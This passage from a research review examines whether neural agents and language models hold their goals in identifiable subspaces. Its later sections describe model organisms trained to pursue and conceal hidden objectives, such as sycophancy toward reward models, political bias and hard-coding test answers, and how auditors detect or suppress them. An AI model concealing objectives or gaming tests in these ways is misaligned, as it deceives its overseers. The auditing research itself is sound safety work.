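θ_*k* = (average activation in long sequences from task *k*) − (average over all tasks).

Subtracting the overall average makes the task vectors add up to zero. When the model is still unsure of the task, its activation should be approximately

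*h* ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_*K*θ_*K* + ν

where μ is the overall average and ν encodes the latest symbol. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues predicted that each weight would match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of that task given the sequence so far.

Two coins make a simpler example. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.75 and coin B with probability 0.25, and either is equally likely to be in use. In long sequences, the average activation is (5, 2) for coin A and (1, 4) for coin B, so μ = (3, 3), θ_A = (2, −1) and θ_B = (−2, 1). After two heads, the probability of coin A is

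0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9.

The mixture is 0.9θ_A + 0.1θ_B = (1.6, −0.8), which gives an activation of (4.6, 2.2) if we leave out ν. The model should predict another head with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

An experimenter can replace the weights with 0.2 and 0.8. The mixture becomes (−1.2, 0.6), the activation becomes (1.8, 3.6), and the model should predict heads with probability 0.35, even though the last two flips were heads. Changing the weights moves the activation along a line when there are two tasks, and within a plane when there are three.

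In the trained models, the weights followed the calculated posterior closely. To test whether the models used these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in the plane of three task vectors with a random mixture. They then compared the model's predictions with those the mixture implied, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the coins, predicting 0.7 when the mixture implies 0.35 gives a divergence of 0.26. In the Markov-chain task, the intervention reduced the divergence from 0.23 to 0.06.

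The divergence was still 0.14–0.20 when the plane was right but its directions were rotated or assigned to the wrong tasks, so the individual directions matter as well as the plane. Linear probes and other standard methods recovered the same task vectors, which counts against the third view in these models. The results don't hold at every depth, since the mixture explained only 52–60% of the variation in the last two layers of the Markov-chain model.

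### A second subspace for new tasks

The same small models could also learn to handle tasks that weren't in their training data. Yan and colleagues trained them on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the model treated a new sequence as a mixture of tasks from its training. When there were many, it learned to estimate the probabilities directly from the sequence, and its activations on new tasks moved into a subspace nearly at right angles to the plane of the common task vectors.

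After any given symbol, a new task can assign the six possible next symbols any probabilities that add up to 1. Describing these probabilities takes five numbers, so a two-dimensional plane would be too small to represent them. The researchers prove more generally that if a model's predictions change smoothly with its activations, it can't predict new tasks accurately while staying close to a much smaller task subspace.

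They tested the two subspaces by removing them separately. These are the results for Markov chains, as a share of what the model gains from seeing the context:

| Part of the activation removed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plane of the task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Second subspace | 2% | 99.6% |

A 100% loss means the context no longer helps the model. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of only 3%. For the second subspace, the researchers subtracted more than the full component, which reverses its contents as well as removing them, so the test doesn't isolate whether the model needs the subspace. But the subtraction hardly affected the common tasks, which is good evidence that the two subspaces have different functions.

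If objectives behave the same way, a subspace that works for familiar goals may not affect how the network handles unfamiliar ones. This is another reason to test held-out goals.

The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker because Yan and colleagues only observed the models' activations. In nearly all of the 12 models they examined, activations for familiar word tasks moved toward the corresponding task vectors as the prompt gained examples, while activations for altered versions of those tasks stayed almost at right angles to those vectors. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three fictional people, the weight on the correct person rose from one third to 0.95.

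### A language without task vectors

The mixture account requires the activation to depend only on the task and the most recent tokens once the sequence is long. Yan and colleagues constructed a case where this doesn't happen. They hid 20 brackets among random symbols, always in a balanced order such as "(()())". The task is to work out which of the 16,796 possible bracket strings the sequence contains.

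To predict a closing bracket, the model may need information about much earlier brackets. At such points, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in its activations. The complete string of brackets so far explained about 97%, while a running count of unclosed brackets explained only 16–42%. By the researchers' definition, the model has no task vectors here, because the activation keeps changing with the whole history of brackets.

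This result is worrying for long tasks, which usually require a record of what has been done. But the task and the progress through it are unusually hard to separate in this example, because each bracket reveals a little more of the task. An agent that learns its goal at the start could keep the goal, such as "fetch the key", in one subspace and its record of progress in another.

### How the examples add up

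In 2025, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this for function vectors in several language models. To isolate one example's contribution, they allowed the last token to attend only to that example and the query. They then looked for weights *w* such that

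*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_*n**v*_*n*.

They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so the weights depended on an example's position and not its content. In their main model, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples restored most of the real vector's effect.

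Some examples identify the task more clearly than others. If the task is to capitalise words, an example whose input is already in capitals fits "copy the word" equally well. In one set of prompts that mixed clear and ambiguous examples, the relevant attention heads gave the clear ones 32% of their attention to examples when the model processed each example separately, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones.

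A good Bayesian would do that, but exact Bayesian weights don't add up linearly. With the two coins, one head gives a mixture of 0.5θ_A and one tail gives −0.5θ_A. If every flip had the same weight, three heads would have three times the effect of two heads and a tail. The correct mixtures are 0.93θ_A for three heads and 0.5θ_A for two heads and a tail, so the effect should be less than twice as large. A linear sum could still be a good approximation, especially if all the examples clearly illustrate the same task.

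### Small subspaces that may hold the answer

A function vector is a single direction for a single task. If the first view is right, there should also be a modest subspace that holds whichever task is current. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, report one in Llama-3-8B with 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They used 34 relations, such as a country and its capital, and compared prompts containing 12 consistent examples with prompts containing corrupted examples. They then patched parts of the activation from the consistent prompts into the corrupted ones.

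| Part patched at layer 30 | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | – |
| The 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The subspace has a smaller effect than the whole activation, so it passes the whole-state check. In a separate test, swapping its contents changed the relation the model followed in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

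It's less clear that the 73 dimensions hold the task rather than the answer. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and Tang and colleagues chose the dimensions that varied most closely with the target outputs. Both prompts in a patching pair contain the same query, so copying the answer from one run to the other would also restore accuracy. The swaps seem to have the same weakness, because they used entities that appear in both relations. If the source run already contains "Paris" as the capital of France, inserting "Paris" into a run about the official language of France will look like a change of relation.

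Patching had almost no effect in the first 15 layers and became much more effective after layer 21, later than the middle layers that worked best for copying a task in the experiments with an unrelated query. We would expect this later rise if the patch mostly carried answers. A subspace learned from unrelated relations also changed the relation in only 3.3% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared subspace for the current relation. Repeating the swaps with different entities in the source and the base would help show whether the patch carries the relation or the answer.

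The subspace in Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, has a similar problem. In their main task, the model names what a description refers to, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They built the subspace from differences between the activations for different descriptions, so it is more likely to represent the concept the model is naming than the task of naming it.

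Their experiments are still useful because they test sufficiency and necessity separately. When Xu and colleagues kept only this subspace and removed everything else, Llama-3.1 70B did almost as well as before, except in the final layers. Removing only the subspace cut the probability of the right answer by more than 60% at the most sensitive layers, but the model could often still do the task. The rest of the activation wasn't needed when the subspace was intact, but it could partly replace the subspace, and a task's subspace could have similar backups.

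### Output language

The language a model writes in is somewhat closer to a lasting objective, because the model has to keep to it throughout a long answer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that controls the output language in seven models from four families. For each layer, he chose, from the main directions of variation, the one that best separated sentences in two languages, and then added a multiple of it while the model was writing.

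In a small Qwen model, pushing along this direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. But the push was five times the average difference between the two languages' activations, which took the activation well outside its usual range. A smaller push in the opposite direction, twice the average difference, reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%.

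Adding the direction at layers across much of the network could switch the model from Chinese to English, but removing it in the early and middle layers left the model writing Chinese almost as before. Only removal at the last layer substantially reduced the share of Chinese characters, to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation of language.

He also checked for side effects with 200 multiple-choice science questions. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, and 92.5% of the correctly formatted answers were right. Stronger steering produced no usable answers. Steering along this direction can thus be fairly specific, but only within a limited range of strengths.

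### Is "which mapping to apply" an objective?

A vector that makes a model give opposites seems to qualify as an internal objective, if an internal objective is the criterion by which a network chooses its output. Changing the vector changes which answer the model favors for every word it receives. The vector also works together with the knowledge stored in the model, as Abel and Ho require of a goal. For example, a vector for "name the capital" doesn't contain the capitals.

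But these tasks don't test whether a model can change its approach to reach a goal, as an agent that wants a key can look for another route when a door is locked. Giving the opposite of "hot" requires no such change. The vector may just select one of many procedures that the model has already learned.

In the small models, the mixture weights are also better described as beliefs about how likely each task is to have produced the sequence. The model's criterion, predicting the next symbol well, never changes. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model blends the predictions for the two coins in those proportions. But an agent that is 90% sure it was asked for the key, not the gem, shouldn't go to a point between them.

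The experiments are therefore better evidence about how language models represent instructions than about how they represent goals they pursue. They are even weaker evidence about objectives instilled by training, because those need not vary with the prompt.

### A test for long tasks

Wang and colleagues name long tasks as an important challenge for their account. A suitable experiment could have a language-model agent explore a building through text and bring back either a key or a gem. Getting either object should take a dozen or more actions, and the layouts should vary enough to distinguish the goal from the next step.

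Researchers would learn a subspace at the token just before one action, then test it before earlier and later actions. They should swap the goal once in some runs and before every action in others. If the agent reconstructs its goal from the instruction before each action, the effect of a single swap will not last, even if the goal always appears in the same subspace. Swapping the goal at the instruction's tokens as well would show whether the agent had restored it from there.

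After a single swap, the agent may write "I need to find the gem" in its reasoning, and this sentence can then guide its later actions even if the swapped subspace has no further effect. In some runs, researchers should therefore remove whatever the agent writes after the swap or hold it fixed. In others, they should lock a door on the way to the new target to see whether the agent looks for another way in.

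If the first view is right, swapping one small subspace will work before every action, and the agent will find its way around the locked door. If the second is right, swaps will change only occasional actions, and redirecting the whole journey will require different edits at many layers and tokens. If the third is right, two subspaces that imply different accounts of the agent's goal could both pass these tests.

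## Do agents trained by reward hold their goal in one place?

Most agents trained by reward have the same task throughout training, so their activations may contain no goal for an interchange intervention to swap. Researchers have still redirected several such agents by editing parts of them. The edited parts might hold a goal, but editing a map, a plan or an estimate of success can also change where an agent goes.

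### A maze agent drawn to two places

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that takes a picture of a maze as input and steers a mouse through it. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes steers the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

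In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. It was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner or near the square where the routes diverge. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps determines how quickly the agent can get there. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues, as shard theory would predict.

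About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes diverge. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

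The channels therefore carry the cheese's location along with other information. Copying their activations from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the agent's action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percentage points over all the squares of 30 mazes. Copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed the probabilities by 0.88 points. For 11 random channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 points, so only the selected channels were sensitive to the cheese's location.

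A much smaller edit could also redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, at a position with no cheese, and the agent often went there. They scored such edits by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the direct route. The average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. These scores describe single steps, so they are not success rates for whole routes. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

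Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find. The edit itself could also explain part of the gap, since one high number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

These edits seem to change the agent's information about where the cheese is, not its goal. Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. The agent then usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, so the vector doesn't represent a general desire for cheese.

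The agent's tendency to head for the corner supports this reading. The edits became less effective the farther the chosen square was from the route to the corner, and the agent often ignores real cheese in such places too. If the channels held the agent's destination, we would not expect later layers to weigh it against the corner. The channels are more likely an input to the choice between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues didn't find the mechanism that makes that choice.

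The corner never moves, so the network doesn't need a channel to track it and could have built the attraction into its weights. Mini and colleagues compared each maze with a version in which a path led farther up, and did find a vector that drew the agent to the corner. If this vector represented a single variable for how much the corner matters, subtracting it should normally make the agent avoid the corner, but it did not.

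### Plans for a goal that the game fixes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso describes work on this game as a way to test whether mesa-optimizers occur in practice. An earlier network with no built-in search had solved more levels when researchers made it wait before its first move. He expected to find candidate plans inside such a network, and evaluations of how well they served its objective.

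In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found their agent's plans in its memory. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. From those numbers, one linear probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction, and another predicted the agent's own steps. Both did far better than probes on the raw board, and the decoded plans improved when the agent had to wait for five steps.

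Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these plans by building 200 levels, each with a short path and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "the agent will never step here" to squares on the short path, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long path. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90–99% of levels, compared with 28–34% for random vectors. Making it push a box the long way worked in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random vectors.

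Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out how a similar network makes its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They could read the plans without probes because, for example, a high value at a square in one of the "down" channels means that a box there will move down. Erasing the values that 59 of these "path channels" carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing those of 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

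The network's weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. This is a search process of the kind that Wentworth hopes to retarget.

However, the search has no obvious place where a different goal could be written in. The weights that process the board start paths at the target squares, so the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be in those weights, as we would expect from the constant-goal argument. The interventions change the route, but the boxes still end up on the targets. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, and writing a false target into them would change a location rather than the rule, as with the cheese.

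The agent's preference for short paths isn't stored as a variable either. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points, so longer paths should have lower values, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that path values don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An experimenter looking for a subspace that encodes the preference would presumably find nothing, although the agent clearly has it. This is good evidence for the second view, at least for this part of the objective.

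Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that it plans internally and that its path values act as a learned value function, which differs from the training reward. The evidence for planning is strong. It's less clear that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer. That definition requires an explicitly represented function that scores the options, but in this network the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score.

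### Why an estimate of success isn't an objective

A value function predicts how much reward an agent will get from its current state onward. Researchers may find this prediction without learning what the agent is trying to do. In the Sokoban network, for instance, Taufeeque and colleagues think the output that predicts reward mostly counts the squares on the planned paths.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar prediction in language models that reason about mathematics. They trained a small non-linear probe to estimate *V*(*s*), the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly given the text *s* so far. Training reduces the squares of the errors

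δ_*t* = γ*V*(*s*_*t*) − *V*(*s*_(*t*−1))

where γ is the discount factor. The last error compares the final estimate with the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If γ is 1 and a new step of reasoning raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the error is 0.3.

The probe remained about as accurate after the researchers removed more than 99% of its inputs. They call the remaining ones value neurons. In a seven-billion-parameter model, they set the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6%. The researchers compared different kinds of question in only one layer, where setting the value neurons to zero made the model much worse at reasoning but left it about as good at recalling facts.

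Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large. Removing such neurons could damage the model regardless of what they encode. The difference between reasoning and recall doesn't rule out this explanation, because reasoning takes more text, which gives small errors more chances to accumulate.

Even if these neurons estimate success, they don't hold an objective. An agent pursuing a key and an agent pursuing a gem may both estimate their probability of success at 0.8. If a door then closes, one agent's estimate may fall to 0.2 while its goal stays the same. Swapping the two estimates would change the agents' confidence but not their goals. Likewise, a model that gets worse at mathematics when it loses its estimate hasn't started pursuing a different goal.

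The neurons could still help researchers look for the objective. Researchers could ask the model for the shortest possible answer instead of a correct one and see whether the same neurons now predict success at the new task. If they did, it would make sense to trace their inputs back to whatever determines what counts as success.

### A game with many goals to choose from

*Searching for Goals* describes Bush's later attempt, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, to retarget an agent in a more varied game. The game, Craftax, resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, and the agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights that can use its recent observations, and it was trained for a billion steps.

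Bush trained linear probes to identify which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

He concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals in its activations. The probes alone can't show this, since the agent could still compute a goal from its observation and store it. The failed steering is better evidence, but the network may not use the directions the probes found, so the failure shows only that those directions don't control the goal.

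Bush then studied the weights, following the work on skill localisation. He trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01–1% of the total, were enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

The change of goal succeeded in the sense that the agent now spends its time on something else. But the further training heavily penalized changes to the weights, so, as with the grafts in RoBERTa, the small number of changed weights may partly reflect how Bush retrained the copies. The result shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's original goals are stored in those weights.

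Bush takes the result as evidence that the agent already had reflexes tied to particular goals, such as gathering coal. He thinks these reflexes become active in the right situation and that the transplanted weights strengthen them. The weights seem specific to each goal, and he sees no way to use them to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. This fits shard theory better than Wentworth's picture of one search with a replaceable target.

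He calls the evidence inconclusive. The rewards alone can't distinguish a stronger cow-hunting habit from planning, because either would lead an agent to kill more cows. A better test would put the cows behind water and check whether the agent with the transplanted weights builds a bridge to reach them. The original agent would have to know how to build bridges, so that a failure couldn't be due to a missing skill.

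### Tasks that an agent has to remember

An agent that can see what to do next has little need to store its goal. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) analyses the opposite case, in which the task *w* is hidden and the agent has to work it out from experience. To act optimally, the agent then needs only the current state and its belief about the task,

*b*_*t*(*w*) = *p*(*w* | everything observed up to time *t*).

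A recurrent network has to carry this belief in its hidden state, while a transformer can recompute it, so a recurrent network is a better place to look for a stored task.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on tasks of this kind. In one, the agent searches for a goal in a 10×10 maze but sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it starts again in the same maze with its memory intact, so it can learn to go straight there. Once it has learned the route, its running state traces the same closed loop on every trip.

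The researchers compared these loops with the agent's routes by finding the directions in each that correlate most strongly with directions in the other. The ten strongest correlations were all above 0.7. In a random network constrained to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three.

They then gave an agent the running state that goes with the best route, but kept only the most strongly correlated directions and randomised the rest. The agent skipped its exploration, and the most common time to settle on the best route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomising only the correlated directions removed the whole advantage. These two interventions are the best evidence among the agents trained by reward here that what the agent has learned about its current task sits in an identifiable subspace, because they test both sufficiency and necessity.

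It's less clear that the subspace holds a goal. The researchers chose its directions because they matched the agent's routes, and a route depends on the walls and the starting point as well as the destination. They could isolate the destination by copying the subspace's activations from a run in the same maze with a different goal, then adding a wall across the usual route. If the agent found another way to the new goal, the subspace would contain more than a memorised series of moves.

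In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) built an agent that receives its destination as a separate input. The agent searches an arena for an unmarked goal whose location changes between episodes. One layer represents the agent's position. When the agent reaches the goal, the system saves that layer's activity and, for the rest of the episode, supplies it to the part of the network that controls movement. When the saved activity was replaced with the activity for a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled there, although the goal was not there.

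This agent was redirected more cleanly than any other here, but its designers built the slot and knew where it was. It's also hard to tell whether the slot holds a goal or a memory of where the reward is, because the goal is defined only by its location. The circling suggests a memory, since an agent whose goal was only to be at the new location could stop there, whereas one that expected a reward would keep looking.

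*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a related experiment on an agent that receives a representation of its goal as an input and prefers places whose representations resemble it. Researchers edited the representation of one room to be the exact opposite of the goal's, and the agent then avoided that room. The agent's preference makes its criterion fairly explicit, but the experiment changed how the agent represented a place and did not change the goal.

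### What seems to make a goal swappable

The agents differ in whether their goals changed during training and in what the experimenters managed to change:

| Agent | Did the goal change during training? | What the edits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | No | Where it acts as if the cheese were |
| Sokoban | No | The route it takes |
| Craftax | Several achievements, with the next one often clear from the observation | Nothing through activations; which achievement it pursues through weights |
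| Recurrent maze agent | Yes, and the agent had to remember it | Whether it already knows the way |
| Arena | Yes, with a separate input for it | Where it goes |

The comparison suggests that agents have a swappable goal when the goal varied during training and they couldn't read it from what they saw. Giving the goal as a separate input makes it even easier to swap. Planning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the Sokoban agent plans well but has no obvious variable for its goal.

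It probably also matters whether the agent meets the same situation with different goals. *EVOKE* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to make decisions, explains that if each situation comes with only one goal, an agent can ignore the goal and learn which action usually follows the situation. The method therefore keeps the situation fixed and changes the goal. For example, on a checkout page, the agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. This encourages the agent to use the goal, though it could still do so by learning a separate habit for each goal.

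With so few agents, these are only hypotheses. The agents also differ in architecture, task and the methods that researchers used on them, any of which could explain the pattern. Testing the hypotheses would require agents of the same design that differ only in their training. Researchers could train recurrent agents in mazes that contain a key and a gem, under five conditions:

- The agent always has to fetch the key.
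- The instruction varies and stays visible, and each maze always comes with the same instruction.
- The instruction varies and stays visible, and each maze comes with both instructions.
- The instruction varies but disappears after the first step, and each maze always comes with the same instruction.
- The instruction varies but disappears after the first step, and each maze comes with both instructions.

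The experiment would need 50 small agents, with ten random seeds for each condition. The researchers would use DAS to look for the goal in the running state halfway along the route in the four conditions with varying instructions. They would test the swaps in rearranged mazes and with a locked door on the way to the new target, and record how many dimensions a successful swap needs.

If memory matters, swaps halfway along the route should work much better in agents whose instruction disappears, because the other agents can reread theirs. If meeting both goals in the same maze matters, agents that had only one instruction per maze should often ignore an unfamiliar instruction in a familiar maze, even before any editing. DAS can't help with the agents that always fetch the key, but researchers could retrain copies of them to fetch the gem, with and without a penalty on changed weights, to see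 whether a small transplant works only when the penalty encourages it.

Researchers should then test all the agents in unfamiliar environments to find out whether those with a swappable goal also pursue it more consistently there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* shows that behavioural testing on this scale is practical. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments that differ from those in training.

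## Can an objective planted by training be found again?

When researchers fail to find a goal in an agent trained by reward, they can't tell whether they missed it or it was never there. They can reduce this uncertainty by using a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known behaviour or objective, and checking what they find against what they planted. Model organisms are usually made by fine-tuning an ordinary language model.

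Model organisms also help with finding goals that never change, which comparing runs of a single agent can't reveal. Their makers still have the original model and can compare the two models' activations on the same text. This works only if fine-tuning changed the activations, and not just the weights that turn them into a choice. Deployed models can't be tested this way because nobody has a copy that is identical except for lacking a hidden objective.

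### Searching without knowing the answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective called reward-model sycophancy and to conceal it. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and a model with this objective tries to give whatever answers it predicts the reward model will score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

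The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which split each activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write that inspecting these features helped reveal the objective. But the teams used several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much they could have learned from the activations alone.

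A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead, and built 56 models for it to investigate. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

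The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only use ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses a second model to write many text fragments, which the investigated model continues outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or edit activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it slightly. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

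These scores are weak evidence of whether a behaviour has its own subspace, because the agent can miss a behaviour even when it has relevant information. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but it kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

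Successes can be equally uninformative about how a model produces a behaviour. Another planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no activation-based tool helped. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. The clue came from what the models had memorised about their training data, so it doesn't show how they decide what feedback to give.

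### Traces of narrow training

Comparing a model with its original can make a planted behaviour surprisingly easy to identify. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and calculated

δ_*j* = average of (*h*_fine-tuned − *h*_original) at token *j*

for the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They translated the vector δ into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. One model had learned to love cats from nothing but lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model brought up coffee for cat lovers.

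The study tested 33 model organisms. An agent that saw these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they removed the shift, the model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data but better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

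A trace that appears on random web pages, where the objective doesn't apply, is unlikely to be the criterion by which the model chooses. It reveals the subject of the training. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice and one trained to warn against it might both show a shift toward stocks and investing. Steering with δ doesn't show that the trace is the criterion either, since very different vectors can change a model's text in the same way.

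### Switching off three planted objectives

The most striking causal result comes from Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, who don't need the original model. They take four other language models and learn a shared dictionary of 65,536 features from their activations. For the model under investigation, they fit a linear map *D* that predicts its activation *h* from the features *z* that are active in the other four on the same text. The part that the map fails to predict is the residual,

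*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

If the activation is (3, 1, 2) and the prediction is (3, 1, 0.5), the residual is (0, 0, 1.5). A second, smaller dictionary then splits the residual into features. Anything the investigated model does that the other four don't should show up in those features.

Wu and Che planted three objectives, each in a version of Mistral and a version of Qwen with about seven billion parameters. The models learned to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for the epicycles of ancient astronomy, or to slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in transcripts where a model pursued its objective than in ordinary ones. A feature related to the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

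They then combined the top six features into one direction and subtracted it at every token the model wrote. Averaged over the three objectives and two models, this is how often the model still expressed its objective:

| Strength of the subtraction | Objective expressed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 14 | 58.8% |
| 15 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 0% |

Subtracting the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

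The effect is about as large as a test of necessity could show, but the controls are weak. Wu and Che measured how often the model expressed the planted objective on ordinary prompts. The rate was zero before and after the intervention, but it would also have stayed at zero if the intervention had ruined the model's answers. They warn that the subtraction can make answers generic, and describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished remedy. A model that writes only generic text would not promote a dessert even if it still had the objective. The steep fall between strengths of 14 and 15 could mean that the objective had lost its influence or that the text had begun to break down. Subtracting random directions of the same size and scoring the quality of the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

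The features may also represent the dessert rather than the aim of promoting it, since phrases such as "signature mousse cakes" were among the texts that activated them most. Blocking the words "Lunaria Mousse" would reduce the rate to zero even if the model still preferred the brand and would choose it from a numbered list. The researchers also suppressed the objectives without trying to replace one with another, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same direction could represent a different objective.

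Ranking the features also requires knowing in advance which transcripts express the objective. The second dictionary learned its features from just 360 transcripts per objective, many of them about the thing it was supposed to find. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th for a method that compares two models. But these methods learned from 400 million tokens, presumably mostly ordinary text, so the difference in data could explain part of the gap.

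### The same quirk, trained in different ways

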